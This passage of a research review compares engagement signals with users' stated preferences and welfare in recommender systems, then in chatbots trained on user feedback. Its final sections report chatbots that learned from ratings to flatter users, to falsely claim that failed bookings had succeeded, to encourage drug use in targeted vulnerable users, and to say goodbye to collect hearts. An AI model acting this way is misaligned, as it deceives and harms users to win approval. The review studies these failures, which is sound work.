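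These figures assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm accurately models their strategies. Even then, a listener has to give up something she would enjoy to get what she wants. In practice, she may not know whether the service has registered her refusals, which makes it harder to judge whether refusing is worthwhile.

### More viewing at Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment on about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. All the researchers worked for Netflix. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made. The improvements moved recommendations away from the biggest hits and toward moderately popular titles. Viewing time rose by 0.37 percent, the number of plays by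 0.62 percent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent.

To interpret such results, the researchers distinguish a title's true utility from its decision utility, which determines what people watch. Decision utility equals true utility plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title, like the bonus in Zielnicki and colleagues' earlier model. Each user watches at most one title, and watching nothing is worth 0. Suppose the bonus is 2 and Netflix stops recommending a hit series to two subscribers and recommends a less famous film instead:

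- The first subscriber's true utility is 1 for the series and 2 for the film. She used to watch the series, because the bonus raised it to 3. Now she watches the film and is better off by 1, but she still watches one title.
- The second subscriber's true utility is −3 for the series and −1 for the film. He used to watch nothing, because even with the bonus the series came to only −1. The bonus now raises the film to 1, so he watches it and is worse off by 1.

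Netflix would record one additional play, from the subscriber who was worse off. A proof in the paper's appendix implies that every additional play in the model has negative true utility, and that all the gains come from people who switch to a better title without watching more. Yet Aridor and colleagues treat higher engagement as the key test of whether the new recommendations serve users better. They reason that people watch a new title only if they prefer it to the alternative, but in their model that preference includes the bonus.

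This doesn't show that the additional viewing on Netflix was bad for people. The negative sign comes from leaving the bonus out of true utility, which is questionable if the bonus represents the effort of searching. Perhaps the film would be worth 1 to the second subscriber once he found it, but the effort of finding it himself would lower his utility by 2. A recommendation saves him that effort, so he is right to watch. If the bonus instead reflects how a large picture at the top of the screen draws his attention, he may be worse off for watching.

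The experiment's other measures don't settle the matter. Users watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57 percent more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles they watched that long fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. People tend to like the titles they add to their viewing less than the ones they would have watched anyway, which could explain both declines. When the researchers tried to adjust for this, they couldn't determine whether the new titles were better or worse matches than the old ones.

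### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. This is a decision about whose welfare to measure, and the doubts about whether people have a true self apply to it too. The decision makes a large difference. In the feed with p = 5/6, the user watches five items after system 2 has had enough, and these have no value in the model. If she enjoyed each of them and that enjoyment counted for 0.6, they would lower her utility by 2 instead of 5, leaving it at 3 instead of 0.

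Anwar and colleagues argue that serving the far-sighted self isn't paternalistic, because users who could choose between recommendation systems at the start would always choose the one that maximizes enrichment. But this assumes that the far-sighted self makes the choice. As with the offers to lock and unlock the queue, users' choice may depend on when the platform asks.

The model also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts how a visit will go. Suppose a user believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9. She expects a visit to be worth 1, but it lasts 14 items and leaves her worse off by 4. If she never corrects her belief, she will keep coming back. Zero is therefore the worst outcome only for users who predict their visits correctly, and a company that maximizes engagement could do much more harm to those who don't.

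People seem to predict their own use fairly accurately on average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recorded how about 2,000 American adults used their phones and asked them to predict their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over the next three weeks. Participants who received no help in cutting down underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. With an error of that size, a user in the model who expects nine items gets about 9.4, which matters only if the visit was barely worthwhile. But the researchers reminded participants of their recent use before asking for predictions, and someone can predict a three-week total well while misjudging many single evenings. More than a third of participants said they often or always used their phones for longer than they intended.

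There is also evidence that most users' utility is some way above zero. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems with social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year. It cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond anything they pay for it. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so common, and its participants were not a representative sample. Still, the gap between the cost and the benefit is large enough to suggest that the typical user has not reached zero utility, even if maximizing engagement could lead there.

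Finally, the model assumes that using a platform doesn't change the user. Allcott and colleagues found that it does. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the first three weeks and 12 minutes less in the next three. Using the apps today therefore makes people want to use them more later. Such a habit needn't be harmful, since people may return to something because they have learned to get more out of it.

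Changes in a user's life outside the platform are harder to fit into the model. Suppose the woman who gets nothing from a feed with p = 5/6 spends so much time on it that her friends stop inviting her out, and W falls from 1 to 0.5. By the formula, the utility of a visit rises from 0 to 5, even though she gets exactly as much from the feed as before. Her utility has gone up only because the alternative has become worse, so a company that measured utility this way would count the loss of her friends as an improvement.

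## How far does engagement depart from what people say they value, and do other signals do better?

The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't observe how much a user values an item. Researchers can ask her, then compare her answer with what she clicks on or what an engagement-based feed would show her.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user several questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

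Users rated tweets from the engagement-based feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement-based feed would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 percent of the time. Users rated political tweets from the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the chronological feed, so a random one would be rated higher only about 45 percent of the time.

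The feeds differed more in tone. Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12).

The ranking had a much larger effect on how much people used Twitter. Users whom the company kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day, according to a review of platform research, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Engagement-based ranking therefore led people to see about 60 percent more tweets, which they seem to have liked about as much as the others. They could still be better off if each extra tweet was worth more to them than the time it took,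 which the survey didn't measure.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and partisan than the engagement-based one. But nearly all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the user's own side didn't get more space.

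The third feed consisted of the tweets users had rated highest, so it was bound to score well on their ratings. That score doesn't show that people would be happier using such a feed for a month. The feed also drew on a small pool of tweets, half of which came from the engagement-based ranking.

### One minute and ten coins

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied young American adults who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed.

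Half the posts came from high-quality sources, such as established news outlets, fact-checkers and science magazines. The rest came from unreliable, conspiracy-minded or extremely partisan sources. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more.

This result comes from only 20 people, and the researchers had screened out anyone who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who did. Their definition of a gap was also easy to meet. Participants had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving its category no more than one coin. They had ten coins for eight posts, so someone who spread them as evenly as possible would give six posts one coin each. That person could count as having a gap after engaging with a post they valued as much as most of the others. By the study's counts, 34 of the 38 people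 tested met the definition.

In the interviews, participants arranged posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young activist. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly arranged feeds did. Kim and colleagues used an invented person so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own tastes, but this moves the answers further from welfare. A participant may think a young activist ought to read fact-checks without expecting to enjoy them herself, much like Sen's third reader, who opens famine reports out of duty.

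### What algorithms learn from quick decisions

Some of the gap may arise because people scroll quickly. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that quick decisions show biases that people would not endorse on reflection, and that algorithms trained on those decisions learn the biases. The paper tests this with favoritism toward one's own group.

In their first experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from recommendations by strangers whose names suggested their race and sex. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the films couldn't explain any favoritism. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

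Participants picked about 18 percent of the films that people outside their group recommended. With plenty of time, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film that a member of their own group recommended, and when rushed, they were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than the others, and the one trained on rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

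Ranking can greatly enlarge a small difference in behavior. Suppose an algorithm ranks twenty films, and its data on them are identical except that members of the user's own group recommended ten. If people pick 21 percent of those ten and 18 percent of the others, the algorithm will put all ten at the top. Their average position will be 5.5, compared with 15.5 for the others.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Favoritism was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm trained on rushed choices again showed more favoritism than the one trained on unrushed choices (3.3 places versus 1.9). Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But the theory predicts that rushing makes people more biased,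 and there was no sign of that in these participants.

The researchers then asked 662 American Facebook users to rate posts among the first 60 in their own News Feed by how much they wanted to see them. Among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In a study of 200 people in India, posts by friends of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher.

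The difference was only about one place in 60, but it was large relative to the effect of the users' own ratings. In the United States, own-race posts in the lowest quarter of ratings ranked above other posts in the next quarter up. News Feed evidently followed users' stated preferences only loosely.

A subgroup of 104 Americans also showed the researchers the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 60 percent of those posts, compared with 51 percent of the ten posts at the top of the feed and 45 percent of the ten that users most wanted to see. Users' engagement therefore differed from their ratings more than Facebook's ranking did, though they could engage only with posts Facebook had shown them.

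Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable favoritism. This result fits the theory, because users report choosing friends more deliberately than they react to posts. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to add them.

Slower answers are not always more impartial. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study had time to consider each tweet, and the feed built from their answers contained fewer tweets from political opponents. People seem to want some favoritism even on reflection.

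### Does the gap show that engagement is wrong?

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that designers make a fundamental mistake in assuming that behavior reveals both what people would rationally prefer and what will make them better off. They distinguish "wants", which are immediately rewarding, from "shoulds", which are better in the long run. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones, so an algorithm trained only on what they stream will learn their wants.

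Saving a film to a list and setting a time limit are choices too. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, participants who could limit their later use of the apps did so, and their use fell substantially. Setting a limit is harder to dismiss than a survey answer because it is an action. It also conflicts with the time the same people would otherwise have spent on the apps, so their actions conflict with each other as well as with what they say. On Bernheim's account, an analyst needs evidence of a misunderstanding before counting one choice and dropping the other.

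Survey answers have their own weaknesses, the most familiar of which is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound respectable. Someone handing out coins in front of researchers may know that science magazines look better than conspiracy theories. Agan and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling Facebook users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed. The purpose of a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" is harder to hide.

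Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with staff from seven platforms, several of whom had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers. The first question is closer to the user's own welfare, while the second invites the kind of moral judgment that Sen distinguished from welfare. A company can also look for wording that gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

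Even a well-worded survey question can be vague. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. They think surveys can help determine which, but a yes to "Do you want to see more posts like this?" could still refer to any of the three.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video app Kuaishou attaches a satisfaction questionnaire to about 0.5 percent of views, and that users respond to fewer than 2 percent of these questionnaires. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, and the people who answer may not be typical.

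Settings are also stated preferences, and they depend on defaults just as choices do. According to a Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that option on. When it was on by default, 35 percent left it on. If the two groups were otherwise alike, Goldin and Reck's method implies that about 1 percent of the people who would choose the same setting under either default want the numbers hidden. But roughly a third of all users follow the default, so their settings don't show what they want.

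Morewedge and colleagues criticize revealed preference but reject replacing behavior with stated preferences. People often know which of two things they like better but cannot explain why, so what they say they want in a feed may be a poor guide to what they will enjoy.

Some evidence also supports using engagement as a signal of what people value. Kuaishou's users engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying, and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. On Facebook, posts that users rated higher tended to appear higher in News Feed. So on average, engagement indicates satisfaction, at least at the time. Kuaishou's questionnaire can appear after seven seconds of a video, so it doesn't measure whether people are still glad the next day that they watched.

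Engagement and approval can also rise together across most posts but not among the posts with the most engagement, which a feed is most likely to show. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 of posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent. Users were less likely than average to call these posts good for the world and more likely to call them bad for it. A company could therefore choose badly by maximizing engagement, even if engagement tracks approval on most posts.

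### Starting from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose a way to estimate how strongly each kind of engagement indicates that a user values an item. They assume that a user either values an item or doesn't, and treat this as a latent variable, one that isn't directly observed. They also need an anchor, a signal whose relation to value they assume. For Twitter notifications, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

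Suppose that users value half of their notifications, and that they press the button on 20 percent of the notifications they don't value and none of the ones they do. If they press it on 14 percent of the notifications they click, then 14/20, or 70 percent, of the clicked notifications must be ones they don't value. A click would then lower the probability that a user values a notification from 50 percent to 30 percent.

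This calculation is wrong if people have to open a tweet to find out that they dislike it. Suppose users who click on an unwanted notification press the button 40 percent of the time. Then only 14/40, or 35 percent, of clicked notifications were unwanted, and a click raises the probability that the user values the notification to 65 percent.

The researchers ran into this problem with three days of data covering millions of Twitter users. At first, their model didn't allow for the fact that clicking on or opening a notification makes people more likely to press the button. Adding that link changed the estimated probability that a user valued a notification:

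| Behavior | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

A company could rank items by these probabilities instead of deciding by hand that a reply is worth ten likes. The model can also learn from combinations of behaviors. For example, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but not if they were already in the app.

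The numbers still depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. To estimate how people behave when they get nothing of value, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of them, though some must have been welcome. They checked whether the resulting ordering looked sensible, but didn't compare it with what users said they valued.

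The figure for replies is especially doubtful, since the paper notes that people sometimes reply because they are angry. If angry people reply instead of pressing the button, the model will wrongly count their replies as evidence of value.

The welfare assumption is that people reject what isn't good for them. Someone who enjoys a feed every evening but regrets it the next morning may never press "See less often", and the model would then classify the feed as good for her.

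### Inferring value from return visits

A user who has had a worthwhile visit has a reason to come back, even after any impulse to reopen the app has passed. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to separate system 1 from system 2. In their model, every visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns. If t is the time since a past visit, that visit adds

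a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

to the current rate. Here a₁ is the average number of extra visits that the content's moreishness directly causes, and a₂ is the number that its utility causes. The b's determine how quickly each effect fades. The key assumption is that b₁ is larger than b₂, so that the effect of moreishness fades faster.

Suppose we measure time in days, with b₁ at 4 and b₂ at 1, and compare two visits:

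| Visit | a₁ | a₂ | Added rate immediately | After one day | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly moreish | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mostly useful | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The moreish visit and the useful one each lead directly to half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counts returns can't tell them apart. But the moreish visit brings the user back within hours, while the useful one still has a noticeable effect the next day. With enough visits to different content, the platform can estimate which features of the content have the lasting effect for a particular user, and rank items by those features.

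Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works if their model is correct and the data meet certain conditions. One is that the two effects fade at different speeds. Another is that the content of a visit doesn't depend on when the user came before, which is hard to satisfy on a platform that adjusts its feed after every visit.

They tested the method only on data simulated from the model. It recovered the users' preferences well, and ranking by utility alone did much better than ranking by utility and moreishness combined when the two conflicted. But one experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to make that many visits. They suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if the users really are similar.

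The method assumes that a lasting tendency to return reflects value to the user. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave out people who keep returning regardless of what their visits are like. The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, when content is so useful that users don't need to come back, as with the two short videos that were enough to fix a tap.

Pinterest has tested a related signal, which is whether people return to the images, called Pins, that they have saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports on a two-month experiment in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, in which a ranking designed to predict these returns raised clicks on saved Pins by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. Going back to something saved earlier is probably more deliberate than tapping on something new, but the experiment mainly shows that a company can get more of a behavior by optimizing for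 it.

### Predicting survey answers for everyone

Platforms can also survey a sample of users about particular posts and train a model to predict the answers from information about the post, the user and their engagement. The model then predicts an answer for every user and post. The platform can add this prediction to its ranking formula with a weight, just as X adds the predicted probability of a reply. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using surveys this way.

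The predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed a bell curve, the post with the higher prediction would be the better of two only 56 percent of the time. The predictions are more useful when there are many posts to choose from, since the post with the highest prediction out of a hundred would, on average, be half a standard deviation better than a typical post.

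Kuaishou also had so few survey answers that they had little influence on a model that learned from an enormous number of clicks and minutes watched. Li and colleagues reserved a small part of the model for the survey answers, so the behavioral data can't overwrite what it learns from them. Training then pushes the main ranking toward videos that users call satisfying and away from ones they call unsatisfying.

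This remedy assumes that people judge correctly what is good for them when surveyed, and that those who answer are a good guide to those who don't. The results also depend on how the question is worded. A company that predicts answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" may end up with a different feed from one that predicts answers to "Was this worth your time?"

Agan and colleagues suggest a more limited use of surveys, in which a company keeps its engagement data but predicts where behavior and ratings diverge. If users click on celebrity gossip far more than their ratings predict, the company can lower gossip's score by the difference. Without ratings, it can compare automatic behavior, such as pausing over a post, with more deliberate behavior, such as writing a comment. This assumes that the more deliberate behavior is closer to what is good for people, which is not always true,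 since people also write comments in anger.

### What happens when platforms use these signals

Companies care about retention, or whether people keep using the service. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention compared with a chronological feed. They also find that companies can often increase retention further by favoring high-quality posts, even if engagement falls at first.

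When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users, turning off some of the rules that demoted clickbait and similar posts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies usually test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, so YouTube and Facebook could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

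Survey answers can improve quality too. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another test, it demoted posts that users were likely to dismiss with the "X" in the corner. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 percent, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10 percent less common.

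Removing the ranking can make a feed's quality worse. In experiments in 2020, a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The usual feeds on both services ranked posts by quality as well as engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement alone.

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Short-video companies have since published some evidence about satisfaction-based ranking. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a 60-day test on 10 percent of Kuaishou's search traffic that compared a ranking designed for satisfaction with one designed for engagement. Users with the satisfaction-based ranking were more likely to keep using the service, and the difference grew during the test. They also clicked and watched more, and they reworded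 their searches less often, which suggests that they were finding what they wanted.

Later improvements have been tiny. *DrEM* (2026) tested adding a correction for noisy predictions to Li and colleagues' survey-based system. In seven days, the correction raised a measure of retention by 0.020 percent and time in the app by 0.124 percent. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which corrects for bias in the satisfaction data, reports gains on every measure and describes small gains as normal for mature systems. Both tests started from systems already designed for satisfaction, so they don't show how much the survey answers had contributed.

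These companies judge satisfaction signals largely by retention and engagement, so a signal that made people happier with less use would look like a failure. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a similar case, an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Independent researchers used a browser extension to filter out posts that were hostile to political opponents or to democracy. Participants' feelings toward the other party improved by about as much as they usually change in three years, but they spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. A company that kept only changes that increased engagement would have rejected this one.

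Effects on users' well-being are much harder to find than warmer feelings toward opponents. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically shift broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. Facebook's 2018 survey about a new ranking meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" was far larger, with 100,000 people, and found no difference in general well-being.

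Ranking may matter little to how well most people's lives go. But an average can hide a large effect on a few users, such as people with eating disorders whose feeds fill with diet videos. These experiments also change what some people see without changing what everyone else posts. If a new ranking led publishers to write fewer angry headlines, people in the comparison group would see fewer of them too, so the experiment would not measure that benefit.

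## What follows for AI systems that learn their objectives from users' behavior?

Recommender systems choose among existing posts and videos, but a chatbot composes its own responses, so the objective it learns in training can affect every sentence it writes. Developers can't easily write down what makes a response helpful, so they usually train the chatbot on people's judgments.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. These picks serve as revealed preferences, and the developer uses them to train a reward model that can score any response. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself.

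### The theory of choice in a reward model

Many reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If option a scores 2 and option b scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses a over b is 73 percent. A gap of three points gives 95 percent, and no gap gives 50 percent. Training infers the scores from people's choices, so if people choose a over b 73 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score a one point above b.

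Unlike WARP, the Bradley-Terry formula allows for reversals, and treats them as random errors that become rarer as the gap in scores grows. It therefore assumes that people seldom choose wrongly when a lot is at stake. That is reasonable if one response is gibberish, but less reasonable if a patient is comparing a reassuring but false explanation of a symptom with a worrying but correct one. The stakes are high, but the patient may have no way to tell which explanation is true.

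Errors that all go in the same direction are a bigger problem than random ones. Suppose an accurate response is worth one point more to people than a flattering one, but flattery makes a response seem two points better than it is. People will then pick the flattering response 73 percent of the time, and the reward model will score it one point higher. Collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the formula is an assumption about the planner, and no one can confirm it from the picks alone.

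The formula also doesn't distinguish error from disagreement. If 73 percent of people always want a short answer and 27 percent always want a long one, nobody has made a mistake, but the reward model still learns the same one-point gap. A chatbot that maximizes the score will then give everyone short answers.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts economists, who mostly try to infer the preferences behind behavior, with engineers, who typically optimize a given objective. Training a chatbot on a reward model combines the two, because the inferred score becomes the objective. The chatbot therefore learns to exploit any mistake in the inference.

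### Comparisons, ratings and usage

Paid comparisons come closest to meeting the theory's requirements, because the developer knows the menu and the annotator sees both responses. The main difficulty is that she is choosing for someone else, under the developer's guidelines, and doesn't have to live with the result. Like the reader who opens famine reports out of duty, she may pick a response for reasons unrelated to her own welfare, and her choices are only indirect evidence of the user's welfare.

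The question annotators answer also affects what a system learns. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators rank the two responses in each pair by how engaging they are, and Meta trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the rankings. The researchers filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model doesn't learn to reward those features for their own sake.

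People may not realize what they are rewarding. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the general priorities people state, such as wanting factual answers, with the responses they rate highly, and finds little relationship between the two. Specific requests were more informative, since people's requests about length were related to how much length affected their ratings.

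A thumbs-up comes from the user, so nobody is choosing on her behalf. But she usually sees only one response, so her rating doesn't rank it above any particular alternative. Few people leave ratings, and a rating can also be a social gesture, as the two potters' likes were. Someone who gets false information from a chatbot may also never find out that it was false, whereas someone who clicks on a misleading headline soon sees the article.

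Usage as a measure of what users value is open to most of the same objections as watch time. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. Sending a message takes time, so it is some evidence that the user finds the conversation worthwhile. But a user may also send another message because the last answer was confusing, or stop because it was complete. Return visits reflect the user's experience of earlier conversations, but also habit and notifications.

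Nie and colleagues found these signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. They relied on annotators' comparisons instead, and used predicted replies and thumbs-up reactions only to help select training examples.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot would learn if its developer trained it directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. There were four settings:

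- Users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs.
- Users asked it to book something, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it.
- Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political views. Each of these behaviors earned better ratings than an honest response.

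In a further experiment, only 2 percent of the users who described temptations rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from information about their character and encouraged only them. Suppose 98 users in 100 give honest advice a thumbs-up, and the other two give it a thumbs-down but would give encouragement a thumbs-up. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 thumbs-up, while encouraging only those two and giving the rest honest advice earns 100. A developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

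Attempts to prevent this behavior had mixed results. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The chatbot often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do but doesn't measure how often real people give them. The models are also old and small by today's standards. Evidence about real users came the following year from OpenAI and Meta.

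### Training on real ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. This account suggests the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

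Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release, and it released the update on the basis of the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". The same kind of feedback had helped to train the model, so it was a poor check on that training.

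Meta's experiment better isolates the effect of ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have done more of both.

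The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

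Users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still trying to talk. Because only about one response in a thousand received a heart to begin with, that version gained about 28 hearts per 100,000 responses. It also said "bye" in about 2,080 more of them.

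The reward model predicted users' behavior well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. When Meta trained the chatbot to raise that score, users did give more hearts, but this does not show that they were getting better answers.

The most worrying result in the simulations was that chatbots singled out vulnerable users. Neither company reported this in its own chatbot. But Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users may have the most trouble telling comfort from help.

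### Engagement as the stated goal

Meta openly optimizes its AI characters for engagement. Nie and colleagues aim to increase both its breadth, which is how regularly people use the characters, and its depth, which is how much people use them when they do.

Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of the model and compared each with its predecessor for seven days. Seven versions increased both breadth, by up to 8.8 percent, and depth, by up to 19.4 percent. The other version, V12, left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9 percent. The reward model scored V12's responses higher than its predecessor's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testers. Training had pushed V12 toward responses that the reward model overrated. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

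A reward model can mislead even a company that wants only engagement. Meta noticed the problem because it could compare the model's score with what users did a week later. A company that aims for users' welfare has no comparable measure to check after a week, so a chatbot could exploit errors in the score for much longer.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue against treating what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. They want developers to measure how months or years of use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives.

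### What models can learn from clicks

Despite these cases, users' behavior can still be useful in training because it contains information that language models otherwise lack. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used records from Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. They tested whether models could identify the headline with the higher click rate in 2,892 pairs where the rates clearly differed.

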